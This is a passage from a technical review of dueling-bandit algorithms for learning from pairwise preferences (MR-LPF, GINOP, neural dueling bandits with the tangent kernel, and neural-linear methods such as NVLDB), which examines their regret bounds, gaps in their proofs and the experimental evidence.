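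Suppose that x and x' both survive the first batch. If the intervals hold, neither option's true win rate against the other can be more than 2βσ below 1/2. Once 2βσ is at most 1/4, all win rates between survivors lie between 25% and 75%. Their utilities then differ by at most 1.1, and one over the slope is at most 16/3. Kayal and colleagues therefore replace κ by 6 from the second batch onwards. The resulting bound on dueling regret is of order

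√(Γ(T) T log(|X|/δ)),

up to further logarithmic factors, where |X| is the number of options and δ the allowed probability of failure.

### Where κ remains

The theorem holds only for T above a burn-in time T₀, which Kayal and colleagues describe as a constant independent of T, but T₀ grows roughly like κ⁴. The first batch must be long enough to bring 2βσ down to 1/4. Its multiplier β contains √κ and its widths also contain κ, so the required length grows roughly like κ². This batch gets only √T of the duels, so T must be at least the square of that length.

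For the earlier example with B = 1, κ = 9.5, λ = 1, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 options, the first batch needs about 12,000 duels even if its information gain is only 1, so T₀ is about 150 million. With B = 5 and κ = 22,028, the same calculation gives a T₀ of about 2 × 10²¹. The constants in the proof are loose, but no realistic study with human annotators comes close to these figures.

The proof also uses too small a multiplier for the second batch. The options in that batch have survived a test that used the first batch's multiplier, which contains √κ, but the final formula substitutes the smaller multiplier of the later batches. A preliminary batch would repair this step. The learner would first run a fixed number of duels to remove the clear losers, then start the regular schedule with κ replaced by 6. The preliminary batch would need about √T₀ duels, or 12,000 in the example, instead of a budget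 of 150 million. The value 6 applies only to slopes at the true utility gaps, but the proof also uses slopes at the fitted gaps, so the learner would also have to keep the fitted gaps between survivors within the same range.

The factor log |X| comes from requiring the intervals to hold for all pairs of options at once. It usually has little effect, since going from a thousand options to a million raises the multiplier by only about a quarter. But if the options are all 100-word texts from a vocabulary of 50,000, log |X| is 1,082 and the multiplier is nearly ten times as large as for a thousand options. The learner would also have to search all those texts for the pair with the widest interval.

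### Three rates for Matérn kernels

Removing a factor of √Γ from the regret bound matters most for rough kernels, whose information gain grows like a power of T. With a Matérn kernel, POP-BO's (ΓT)^(3/4) bound is sublinear only when d < ν, and the Γ√T bound of MaxMinLCB and several other rules is sublinear only when d < 2ν. MR-LPF's √(ΓT) bound is sublinear in every dimension. The table gives the exponents of T for ν = 2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. An exponent of 1 or more means the bound gives no useful guarantee.

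| Dimension d | (ΓT)^(3/4) | Γ√T | √(ΓT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.93 |

The last column equals (ν + d)/(2ν + d). Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) that no algorithm can have a smaller exponent for numerical scores with normal noise. Hu and colleagues name three score-based algorithms that achieve this exponent, including Batch Pure Exploration, the model for MR-LPF.

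### Are comparisons as good as scores?

The learner can recommend any option that survives the last batch. Kayal and colleagues show that x* beats this option with probability at most 1/2 plus a multiple of √(Γ(T)/T), up to logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes that the last batch is the longest, which is false when that batch only uses up the remaining duels, such as the 112 above. The bound still holds because the final survivors also survived the longest batch.

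For a Matérn kernel, √(Γ(T)/T) shrinks like T^(−ν/(2ν+d)). Bringing the excess down to ε therefore takes a number of duels of order

ε^(−(2 + d/ν)).

Scarlett and colleagues' lower bound for scores has the same order. Kayal and colleagues conclude from this that finding a nearly optimal option requires no more comparisons than scores.

Kayal and colleagues acknowledge that Scarlett and colleagues' lower bound does not formally apply to duels. They consider a learner that receives two noisy scores but looks only at which is higher. If the noise in each score follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the results follow the BTL model exactly. Any method that succeeds with T duels therefore also succeeds with 2T such scores, so duels need at least half as many queries as scores with Gumbel noise. But Scarlett and colleagues assume normal noise, so Kayal and colleagues call the comparison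 an informal justification of their own bound, not a proof that it is optimal.

The missing step is probably small. Lower bounds of this kind depend on how hard it is to tell similar functions apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of their answers. Zhang and colleagues show that for one duel this divergence is at most an eighth of the squared difference between the gaps the two functions predict. For a numerical reading of the gap with normal noise of variance 4, it is exactly an eighth. A duel is therefore never more informative, by this measure, than such a reading, so the argument for normal noise should carry over with different constants.

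Even a complete proof would only show that the two numbers of queries grow at the same rate, and the constants can differ greatly. Suppose each score has noise variance 0.25. Subtracting two scores gives a reading of the gap with variance 0.5, while one duel between equally good options is as informative as a reading with variance 4. Two scores are then as informative as eight duels, and the advantage is larger if the scores are more precise or the duel is lopsided. This fits Lazzaro and colleagues' catalyst experiment, in which scores led to much lower regret than the same number of comparisons. According to the theorem, this advantage does not keep growing as the target error shrinks.

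### MR-LPF against MaxMinLCB

Kayal and colleagues tested MR-LPF against MaxMinLCB, averaging over 60 runs. To build a utility inside a known RKHS, they assigned random values to 10 points between 0 and 1 and used the mean of a kernel regression fitted to those points. They did this for the squared-exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν = 2.5 and ν = 1.5, running 300 duels on each. They also ran 2,000 duels on the Ackley function and on Pásztor and colleagues' restaurant problem.

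MR-LPF had lower average regret in all five tests. Its regret on the current duel stays high and roughly constant within a batch, then drops sharply when the batch ends. With 2,000 duels, the batches have 45, 300, 775 and 880 duels, so the learner first discards options after 45 answers.

All these runs are much shorter than T₀, and the multipliers were fixed or tuned instead of following the theorem, so the results do not test the theorem directly. They also provide little evidence about very large κ. On the Ackley function, utility gaps were at most 3, which gives a κ of 22.

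Other evidence on the same comparison is mixed. In Lazzaro and colleagues' Ackley test with 300 duels, MR-LPF did much worse than Thompson sampling, which performed similarly to MaxMinLCB. Run length may explain part of the difference, because MR-LPF explores heavily at first and benefits later. But it can't explain all of it, since MR-LPF performed best in Kayal and colleagues' tests, which also used 300 duels. Differences in kernels, tuning and implementation may matter as much as the selection rule.

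### GINOP: one score for the whole pair

Ben Yahmed and colleagues keep κ out of the leading term without batches, and their method does not require a kernel. Their algorithm, Generic INformative OPtimism (GINOP), works with any class of bounded utility functions that contains the true one. It builds a likelihood-ratio set around the best fit f̂ and duels the pair that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(x') + ω(x, x').

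The last term, ω, is the most that the utility gap between x and x' can differ across any two utility functions in the set. With symmetric intervals, ω is the full interval length, 2βσ.

In the earlier example, options A, B and C have estimated utilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The scores are 2.8 for A against B and 2.9 for both pairs that include C, so GINOP duels C against one of the others. If all the intervals were half as long, A against B would have the highest score, 2.3. A duel of A against itself scores 2.0 with either interval length, because its ω is zero.

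The average regret of each duel is at most ω(x, x') if the confidence set contains the true utility. To see this, replace x by x* in the chosen pair. The score cannot increase, so

f̂(x*) − f̂(x) ≤ ω(x, x') − ω(x*, x').

Replacing x' by x* gives a similar inequality with −ω(x*, x). The true losses of x and x' exceed the estimated ones by at most ω(x*, x) and ω(x*, x'), respectively. Adding these inequalities cancels the ω terms containing x*, so the two true losses sum to at most 2ω(x, x').

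### The eluder dimension

The sum of these disagreements over all duels still needs a bound, and without a kernel, information gain cannot provide one. In 2013, Russo and Van Roy introduced a substitute, the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which each query could reveal a large error in some function that fits all the earlier queries.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues adapt this idea to duels. Let h(z) be the true utility gap of a pair z, and h_u(z) the gap under another utility u. A pair z is independent of earlier pairs z₁, …, zₙ at scale ε if some u in the class satisfies both

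Σⱼ KL(zⱼ) ≤ ε² and s'(h(z)) [h_u(z) − h(z)]² > ε².

Here KL(zⱼ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true answer distribution for zⱼ to the one u predicts. The first condition requires u to predict the earlier answers well, and the second requires u to be wrong about the new pair. The locally sensitive eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of its predecessors at some common scale above ε.

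The slope s'(h(z)) gives errors on lopsided pairs little weight. A utility that is off by 2 on a tied pair has a weighted error of 1, while the same mistake on a pair with a gap of 10 has a weighted error of only 0.0002. The dimension is of order d log(1 + 1/ε) for d linear features and at most of order Γ(T) for a kernel, with no factor of κ in either case. The dimension depends on the true utility, so nobody can compute it in an application, but GINOP does not need its value.

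A definition without such weighting can lead to much worse bounds. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) proved in *Eluder dimension* that the ordinary, global version can grow exponentially with the range of the utility. But the constant in the exponent is so small that the result has little bearing on realistic problems. For the sigmoid, when utilities range over [−S, S] and there are enough features, the exponential factor is exp(S/4300), which is about 1.001 for S = 5.

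Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid the exponential growth in the leading term by counting only errors below a certain size, and they bound the number of larger errors separately. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the number of larger errors may grow linearly with T. Their objection concerns a definition that required accuracy for all options at once. The definition in the corrected version of Bakhtiari and colleagues' paper counts errors only on the options actually chosen.

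### Why low regret keeps duels informative

If E is the locally sensitive eluder dimension and N the covering number of the class of loss functions, GINOP's regret is of order

√(T E log N) + κ E² log N,

up to logarithmic factors. The leading term has no κ because the best possible duel is x* against itself, a tie, where the sigmoid is steepest. The utility gap in any duel is at most twice its average regret, so a learner cannot hold many lopsided duels without paying for them. The second term covers the lopsided duels it does hold.

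In concurrent work, Zhang and colleagues draw a consequence for the choice of regret measure. Weak regret counts only the better option in each duel, so a learner can keep it at zero by pairing x* with a very bad option. But the answers to such duels give almost no information about the size of the gap. Keeping both options good is therefore useful even for a learner that needs only one.

The SI-CDB algorithm puts the option with the highest estimated utility in the first slot. With symmetric intervals, its rule for the second slot is the same as GINOP's with the first slot fixed, so SI-CDB searches through single options instead of pairs. In the example, it duels A against C.

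For linear utilities, GINOP's bound is of order d√T + κd³, and its leading term matches a known lower bound for duels. SI-CDB's bound is of order d√(BT) + d²B²κ², where κ is its largest possible value given the bound B. In both bounds, the second term is small relative to the first only when T is large. For example, with 10 features and κ = 22,028, κd³ is about 22 million, and d√T does not exceed it until T reaches about 5 trillion.

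For kernels, E and log N are both of order Γ, which gives a bound of Γ√T + κΓ³. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. Their bound supports this for linear utilities, but for kernels its leading term exceeds the optimal rate for direct rewards by a factor of √Γ. With a Matérn kernel, the κ term is of lower order only if ν > 3d/2, which they state as an assumption. For ν = 2.5, this holds only in one dimension. In two dimensions, the κ term grows like T^0.86 and the Γ√T term like T^0.79. In three or more dimensions, the κ term grows faster than T. MR-LPF has the better bound for kernels if the gaps in its proof can be closed.

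Both general algorithms are also hard to run. SI-CDB's guarantee assumes that the learner exactly solves an optimisation problem over all plausible utilities in every round. GINOP has practical formulas for linear and kernel utilities, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient method for general classes to future work.

### Experiments with GINOP

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP for 2,000 duels with 30 options in each of three settings and averaged the results over 20 trials. When the utility was linear in 10, 15 or 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier linear algorithms. On the Ackley function with a Matérn kernel, it clearly beat POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, while MR-LPF had similar regret. When the utility was a cosine of a weighted sum of 10 features, GINOP had lower regret than two neural-network algorithms.

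They attribute these results to GINOP's better dependence on κ. MR-LPF also reduces the role of κ and performs similarly, which is consistent with this explanation. But κ was at most 57 in the linear tests, and at most 9.5 in the cosine test because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. The algorithms also differ in how they choose pairs and how wide their intervals are, so the tests do not isolate the effect of κ. The kernel test also provides little evidence about learning from similar options. Its length scale is very short, as in Lazzaro and colleagues' Ackley test, so neighbouring options have a similarity of only 0.01.

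## Neural-network utilities and the tangent-kernel argument

*Neural Dueling Bandits*, by Verma, Dai and colleagues, goes beyond linear and kernel utilities in practice by modeling the utility with a neural network and retraining it as answers arrive. Its regret bound still comes from kernel theory. During training, a very wide network behaves like a kernel method whose kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), depends only on the network's structure and random starting weights.

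### Why a very wide network is nearly linear

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

F(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x),

where each aⱼ is fixed at +1 or −1, the input x has length 1, and the weights in wⱼ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A unit is on if wⱼ·x is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, F(x) is exactly linear in the weights.

Suppose that training has to raise the output for one input by 1. About half the units are on, and it is enough to shift wⱼ·x by 2/√m in each of them. With 10,000 units this shift is 0.02, while wⱼ·x typically starts at a size of about 1, so only about 0.4% of the units switch off. With 50 units the shift is 0.28 and about 6% switch off. The wider the network, the less each weight has to move, and the better the following approximation becomes:

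F(x; w) ≈ F(x; w₀) + ∇F(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

Here w₀ stands for all the starting weights, and the gradient ∇F lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The starting gradient acts as a list of features for x, and training only adjusts the coefficients w − w₀. The inner product of two such gradients, suitably scaled, is the NTK, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. As the width grows, the randomness in the starting weights averages out and the kernel approaches a fixed formula. If training changes both layers of the example network, two inputs at an angle α have similarity

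k = [sin α + 2(π − α) cos α]/(2π),

scaled so that an input has similarity 1 with itself. The similarity is 0.80 at 30 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. Near zero it falls in proportion to the angle, so the kernel has a sharp peak. The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 has the same kind of peak, and both kernels allow rough functions.

*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) used the NTK for bandits with numerical scores. Its regret bound depends on an effective dimension, a log-determinant that roughly counts the directions in feature space that matter for the available options. Applying linear bandit theory directly would give a bound that grows with the number of weights, which is useless for a very wide network.

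### NDB-UCB and NDB-TS

In the setting of Verma and colleagues, the learner sees K options in each round and duels two of them. It trains the network by minimising the cross-entropy loss

L(w) = −(1/m) Σᵢ log s(±[F(xᵢ; w) − F(xᵢ'; w)]) + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

with a plus sign if xᵢ won and a minus sign if it lost. The penalty discourages the weights from moving far from where they started. If the linear approximation were exact, minimising this loss would be the same as the kernelized logistic fit with the NTK as the kernel. The width σ(x, x') also has the usual formula, with the starting gradients (divided by √m) as features and noise variance λκ.

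Both of their algorithms put the option with the highest predicted utility in the first slot. They choose the second option differently:

- NDB-UCB picks the x' that maximises F(x') + νσ(x', x), where x is the first option and ν is the confidence multiplier.
- NDB-TS draws a value for each x' from a normal distribution with mean F(x') − F(x) and standard deviation νσ(x', x), and picks the option with the highest draw.

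In the earlier example, options A, B and C have estimated utilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the widths against A are 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. With ν = 1, NDB-UCB scores A at 1.0, B at 1.3 and C at 1.1, so it duels A against B. NDB-TS duels A against B in about 31% of rounds, A against C in 16%, and A against itself in the other 53%. Verma and colleagues exclude duels of an option against itself from the training data.

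Fixing the first option leaves only K − 1 pairs to compare, but the number of operations needed to compute each width grows with the square of the number of weights. Even a small network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has about 2,800 weights, which gives a matrix of 7.8 million entries. Later methods reduce the computation by using only the gradients of the last layer. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) adapts the approach to answers that arrive late or never.

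### The proof

The first step shows that the weights stay close to their starting values. Verma and colleagues set up the network so that every output is initially zero, which makes every duel a predicted coin toss and gives a loss of t log 2/m after t duels. Training can only lower the loss, so the penalty cannot exceed this amount, and the distance moved is at most 2√(t/(mλ)). Within that distance, the output differs from its linear approximation by at most

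ε = C L³ (t/λ)^(4/3) √(log m)/m^(1/6),

where L is the number of layers of weights and C an unspecified constant.

The second step bounds the error of the linear fit. If the network is wide enough, some set of coefficients reproduces the true utility exactly on all the options that appear, and B bounds its norm. The gradient-ellipsoid argument then applies with the NTK features, plus small corrections for the approximation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair in every round satisfies

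|[f(x) − f(x')] − [F(x) − F(x')]| ≤ νσ(x, x') + 2ε,

where ν = B + √[(κ/λ)(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ))] + 1/√(λκ)

and d̃ is the effective dimension. The noise term is twice as large as in the ellipsoid for kernels, only because the proof uses a looser bound on the noise in a binary answer.

This step has a gap. The proof can turn a small difference in gradients into a small difference in weights only if the sigmoid's slope is at least 1/κ at utility differences between the true and fitted ones. But Verma and colleagues define κ from the true utilities alone. If one option happens to have won all its duels, the network may overestimate its lead, and the slope there may be smaller than 1/κ. Restricting the network's outputs to the range of the true utilities would restore the bound on the slope. The proof would then need another change, because it also assumes that the gradient of the loss is exactly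 zero where training stops, and the gradient may not be zero at a constrained optimum.

The third step bounds the regret of one NDB-UCB duel, ignoring ε. The regret of the first option, x, is at most F(x*) − F(x) + νσ(x*, x). The second option, x', is chosen to maximise this expression in place of x*, so the regret of x is also at most F(x') − F(x) + νσ(x', x). Since x has the highest predicted utility, F(x') − F(x) is at most zero, and the regret of x is at most νσ(x', x). The regret of x' equals the regret of x plus f(x) − f(x'). When the bounds on these two terms are added, the predictions cancel, leaving at most 2νσ(x', x). The average regret of the two options is therefore at most 1.5νσ(x', x).

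Finally, the log-determinant bounds the sum of the squared widths, as it does for kernels. The result is

R(T) ≤ 1.5[κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λκ) + 1]√(2c₀Td̃) + 1,

where c₀ ≥ 1 is an upper limit on the squared length of the feature differences. The leading term is of order κd̃√T. NDB-TS has a bound of the same order with much larger constants. For later duels, its proof limits the expected loss to about 40 widths instead of 1.5, and the multiplier also contains an extra factor that grows slowly with t.

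### Width: 10^42 units in theory, 50 in practice

The approximation errors in the proof grow like T^(7/3) and shrink like m^(−1/6) as the width m increases. Keeping them below 1 requires a width of order T^14, since 6 × 7/3 = 14. For 1,000 duels, this is 10^42 units per layer. The full condition on the width also contains κ³ and L^21. With κ = 9.5, λ = 1 and three layers of weights, the required width is about 2 × 10^51, not counting an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor.

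The networks in the experiments have a width of 50. For that width, three layers and 1,000 duels, the formula for ε gives about 280,000 times the constant C, while the utilities are supposed to lie between −1 and 1. The confidence theorem therefore provides no useful guarantee for such a network.

The width requirement is a sufficient condition, and much of it probably comes from the method of proof. In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Oh, Park and Paik (2025) list a requirement of order T^7 for the corresponding algorithm with numerical scores. They attribute the extreme width for duels to the lack of a closed formula for the fitted weights. Their own last-layer method needs width of order T^6, which is still 10^18 units for 1,000 duels. A narrow network may well work, but the theorems don't cover that case.

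### How fast does the effective dimension grow?

Verma and colleagues define the effective dimension as

d̃ = log det(I + H'/(λκ)),

where H' adds up the outer products of the feature differences, over all pairs of options in all T rounds. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) points out that papers on neural bandits define the effective dimension in slightly different ways, so their values are not directly comparable. Up to the factor ½, this is the information gain formula applied to every pair the learner could have chosen. Verma and colleagues expect d̃ to be larger than in bandits with numerical scores for this reason, and attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning from preferences. But their proof only needs the log-determinant of the pairs actually chosen, which is at most 2Γ(T). Using Γ(T) would remove the inflation, and the bound would have the same order as for the kernel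 rules, κΓ√T.

For either version, regret is sublinear only if the effective dimension grows more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues assume that it does. Known rates for the NTK give little support for this as a general assumption. According to *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), the best known upper bound on the information gain of this kernel for ReLU networks (networks whose units compute max(0, ·)) with d inputs is of order

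T^((d−1)/d).

This is also the Matérn rate for ν = 1/2 on a surface of dimension d − 1, as expected from the sharp peak and the restriction to inputs of length 1. With two inputs, Γ√T is already of order T. With the five inputs used in the experiments, it is of order T^1.3, so the bound is too weak to guarantee anything.

Kassraie and Krause (2022), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, solved this problem for numerical scores. Their algorithm sorts the observations into groups so that the queries in a group do not depend on that group's answers. This removes a factor of √Γ, much as batches do in MR-LPF. The regret per round then falls as T^(−1/(2d)). It goes to zero in every dimension, but slowly, since halving it takes 2^(2d) times as many rounds (about 1,000 times for d = 5).

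An upper bound on Γ does not show that the effective dimension really grows that fast, and similar or clustered options could keep it small. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, give a lower bound that depends on another assumption in these theorems. The proofs require the NTK matrix of all the options in all the rounds to be positive definite, with every eigenvalue at least some λ₀ > 0. Deb and colleagues show for numerical scores that if λ₀ stays constant as T grows, the effective dimension grows almost linearly in T. The same reasoning applied to duels gives

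d̃ ≥ T(K − 1) log(1 + Kλ₀/(λκ)).

With 1,000 duels, five options per round, κ = 9.5, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 205, while √T is 32. Keeping d̃ below √T requires λ₀ to shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant. λ₀ does shrink when new options resemble old ones, so the assumptions are compatible, but only if the smallest eigenvalue is not treated as a constant.

Even a slowly growing effective dimension can make the bound useless at realistic sample sizes. Suppose the utilities lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2T and κ is 9.5. With c₀ = 1, the leading term of the bound is about 20d̃√T, which is below 2T only if d̃ is less than √T/10. Suppose also that each round offers five random directions in five dimensions. The tangent kernel of the one-hidden-layer network contains a linear kernel, which alone contributes about 30 to d̃ after 1,000 duels when λ = 1.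 The bound is then about 19,000, although regret cannot exceed 2,000. With only the linear part, the bound would fall below 2T after about 370,000 duels, and the nonlinear part of the kernel would raise that number.

### Distinct options and the constant B

*Neural Logistic Bandits* notes that the NTK matrix is positive definite if no two inputs are parallel. This condition excludes the simple case where the learner keeps choosing from one fixed set of options, because a repeated option gives the matrix two identical rows. The restaurant problem would violate it in the second round. The violation is mostly formal, since the condition is meant to ensure that the gradient features can represent the true utility, and one could list each distinct option just once.

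Near-duplicate inputs cause a more serious problem. If two inputs are one degree apart, their similarity under the kernel for one hidden layer is 1 − 1/360, so λ₀ is at most 1/360. One of the width conditions contains λ₀^(−4), which is then at least about 1.7 × 10^10. Two versions of a text that differ in a single word could easily be this close.

The constant B must satisfy

√(2uᵀH⁻¹u) ≤ B,

where u lists the true utilities of all the options and H is their NTK matrix. Without the factor 2, the expression under the root is the squared norm of the smoothest function in the NTK's RKHS that passes through these utilities. If f belongs to that RKHS, B can stay constant as T grows. Otherwise it may keep growing, and nobody can calculate it in advance because it depends on the utilities the learner is trying to find.

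There is also a tradeoff between B and the effective dimension. A large eigenvalue of the NTK matrix adds to the log-determinant, while a small one adds to B if the utilities have a substantial component along its eigenvector. Both quantities are small only if the utilities lie mostly along a few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Deb and colleagues use this tradeoff to construct cases in which an adversary fixes the options and utilities beforehand and the bounds for two score-based neural algorithms grow linearly in T. The algorithms' actual regret may be lower, but the result shows that using a network does not remove the need for a kernel that suits the utility.

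### Experiments with square and cosine utilities

Verma and colleagues tested their algorithms on two synthetic utilities, 10(x·θ)² and cos(3x·θ). Each round offered K = 5 options, each with d = 5 features drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the hidden vector θ came from the same range. They simulated the answers with the BTL model and repeated each experiment 20 times. The comparison included three linear methods: LinDB-UCB and LinDB-TS, which are linear versions of their own algorithms, and CoLSTIM, an earlier dueling bandit algorithm.

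NDB-UCB and NDB-TS had lower average and weak regret than all three linear methods, whose regret grew linearly. The researchers tuned the multiplier for the linear methods and used the same value for the networks, so the tuning did not favour the networks. In further tests, the regret of both neural algorithms increased as the number of options or features rose from 5 to 25.

But these utilities make it easy for the networks to beat linear methods. Both utilities give x and −x the same value, and the options are spread symmetrically around zero, so with random pairs the best linear fit has all its weights at zero, as in the room-temperature example. The experiments show that the networks learn something useful, but a comparison with a kernel method would have been more informative.

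The algorithms in these experiments also differ from those in the theorems in nearly every respect.

| | Theorems | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer width | Order T^14 | 50 |
| Features used for σ | Starting gradients, divided by √m | Current gradients, without the division |
| Penalty in the loss | Distance from the starting weights | Size of the weights |
| Multiplier ν | Grows with √d̃ | Fixed at 1 |
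| Training | Until the gradient of the loss is zero | 50 gradient steps after every 20 duels |
| Range of the utility | −1 to 1 | Wider for the square utility |

Some of these differences are large. In the example with random directions, the theorem's multiplier after 1,000 duels would be above 18. For the square utility, a vector θ with coordinates of average size 0.5 allows utilities from 0 to 62.5, which makes κ as large as 10^27. Most duels would also be so lopsided that the answers contain hardly any noise. The cosine utility stays between −1 and 1, so it fits the theorem better.

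Using the current gradients matters most for the argument. Verma and colleagues recompute them in each round for all past options. This would make almost no difference in the regime of the theorem, where the network is wide enough that its gradients hardly change, but in a network of width 50 they may change considerably. The log-determinant argument then fails because it sums the contributions of fixed features. When features change, the confidence width of a pair can increase after a duel. It can also shrink because the network now treats the two options as similar, even though no answer has shown that they are equally good.

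### What fixed features leave out

A network in the lazy regime stays close to its starting weights, so it learns how to weight its features but does not learn new ones. Verma and colleagues prefer networks to Gaussian processes because they consider networks better at modelling highly complex functions. Yet their proof treats the network as almost equivalent to a Gaussian process with the NTK, and they note that the width is a Gaussian process's posterior standard deviation. The theorem therefore cannot account for any advantage a network has from learning features.

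The square utility shows how much this could matter, because it depends on x only through a single direction θ. The NTK treats all directions alike, so a learner that uses it has to estimate a general quadratic function, which has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. With a hundred features that is 5,050 coefficients, whereas a network that finds θ needs to learn only about a hundred numbers. The main experiments use five features, where the general quadratic has only 15 coefficients, so they would hardly reveal the difference even if they included a kernel method.

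Learning features also introduces errors that the lazy theory leaves out. Oh and colleagues note that some algorithms for linear utilities have regret of order d, with no growth in T, when the answers contain almost no noise. They could not prove the same for a network, because errors in the learned features accumulate and bias the fit. Noise in the answers is therefore only one source of a neural learner's uncertainty, and a width computed from the current features does not account for possible errors in those features.

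Verma and colleagues did not measure how far the gradients moved during training, so it is unclear which regime their networks were in. Comparing NDB-UCB with the starting gradients, NDB-UCB with the current gradients, and the kernelized logistic fit with the NTK would separate the effects of the kernel, the trained predictions and the changing features. Verma and colleagues also suggest language models as an application, where a reward model usually starts from a pretrained model whose features already contain a great deal about text. A linear approximation around pretrained weights might be much better than one around random weights, but the proof does not cover that case because it relies on random starting weights and outputs that begin at zero.

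## Exploration with last-layer features

Combining a network with confidence widths takes less computation if the uncertainty is calculated for the last layer only. In most networks this layer is a linear head, which multiplies a feature vector φ(x) by a weight vector θ. A neural-linear bandit uses the rest of the network to supply the features and treats only θ as uncertain. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 2018 benchmark by Riquelme and colleagues, who found that bandits with numerical scores did better when they learned the features and estimated the uncertainty separately.

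### The matrix V and the width

Write Δᵢ = φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ') for the feature difference in the i-th duel. The learner stores the matrix

V = λI + Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ,

and the width of a pair with feature difference Δ is

σ(x, x') = √(ΔᵀV⁻¹Δ).

The regularizer λ represents what the learner knows before any duels, and each outer product ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ adds information in the direction of one comparison. When λ = 1, this width equals the width of the dueling kernel for a linear utility with noise variance 1. For other values of λ, it is that width divided by √λ.

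Suppose there are two features and λ = 1. Nine duels between options that differ by 1 in the first feature but not in the second make V diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The width along the first feature falls from 1 to 1/√10 = 0.32, while the width along the second stays at 1. A pair that differs by 1 in both features has width √(0.1 + 1) = 1.05, almost all of it due to the second feature. One duel between options that differ by 1 in only the second feature would reduce the width along that feature to 0.71.

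Using only last-layer features saves a lot of computation. For a reward model with seven billion weights and 4,096 last-layer features, V has about 17 million entries, while a matrix for all the weights would have about 5 × 10^19.

### Frozen features

If the network stays fixed while the answers arrive, and the utility is linear in its features, the problem is a linear dueling bandit, so the bounds for linear utilities apply even if the network isn't wide. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) studies this setting with prompts as contexts and responses as options. It cites a worst-case lower bound of order d√T, where d is the number of features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) lists an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

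With 4,096 features, d√T exceeds T until T reaches about 17 million. Exploration may be easier with real embeddings if their feature differences lie mostly along a few directions. The widest-pair calculation can show in advance whether they do.

### Retrained features

Retraining the network can improve the features, but it also makes V out of date. In the two-feature example, suppose retraining swaps the axes, so the nine pairs now differ in the second feature. The old V still gives the first axis a width of 0.32, although no duel has tested what that axis now represents. It gives a width of 1 to the nine pairs the learner has already compared.

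Riquelme and colleagues dealt with this by storing all the data and recalculating the features of every past option after each round of training. In the example, this gives V the correct entries, 1 and 10. When they limited the memory, performance dropped significantly. Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, proposed a way to carry the old uncertainty over to the new features. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) made it fully online in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*. Their algorithm searches for a starting matrix that gives the stored options the same variances with the new features as they had with the old ones. It performed about as well as unlimited memory on a variety of datasets.

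The method assumes that the reward is almost linear in every set of features the network produces during training. Nabati and colleagues concede that this assumption may be too strong. As in NDB-UCB, the width also ignores possible errors in the learned features, and recalculating V does not fix this.

### NVLDB

Neural Variance-Aware Linear Dueling Bandits (NVLDB), by Oh and colleagues, applies the neural-linear idea to duels with retrained features. Let pᵢ be the network's predicted win probability in the i-th duel. The answer then has estimated variance vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.02 for a duel that goes 98 to 2. NVLDB gives each duel the weight

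wᵢ = 1/max(vᵢ, ε₀²),

where the constant ε₀ prevents the weight from growing without limit. It trains the network on the weighted logistic loss

−Σᵢ wᵢ log(predicted probability of the i-th answer) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the starting head, and it uses the same weights in V = λI + Σᵢ wᵢΔᵢΔᵢᵀ. After each round of training, it fits the head once more with the other layers fixed.

Oh and colleagues combine this with three rules for choosing the pair. The asymmetric rule is the same as NDB-UCB's, and the candidate-based rule is the maximum-information rule. The optimistic symmetric rule maximises a score of the same form as GINOP's, and with a multiplier of 1 it chooses A and B in the running example. Each rule also has a Thompson sampling version, which replaces the bonus with a random draw.

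### Does the weighting help?

Oh and colleagues aim to give noisy answers less weight. This is right for numerical scores, where a less noisy reading gives more information about the utility. In a duel, however, the information about the utility gap is proportional to v, not to 1/v, and Oh and colleagues themselves note that the Fisher information equals the variance. Their weights are therefore largest for lopsided duels, which reveal the least about the gap.

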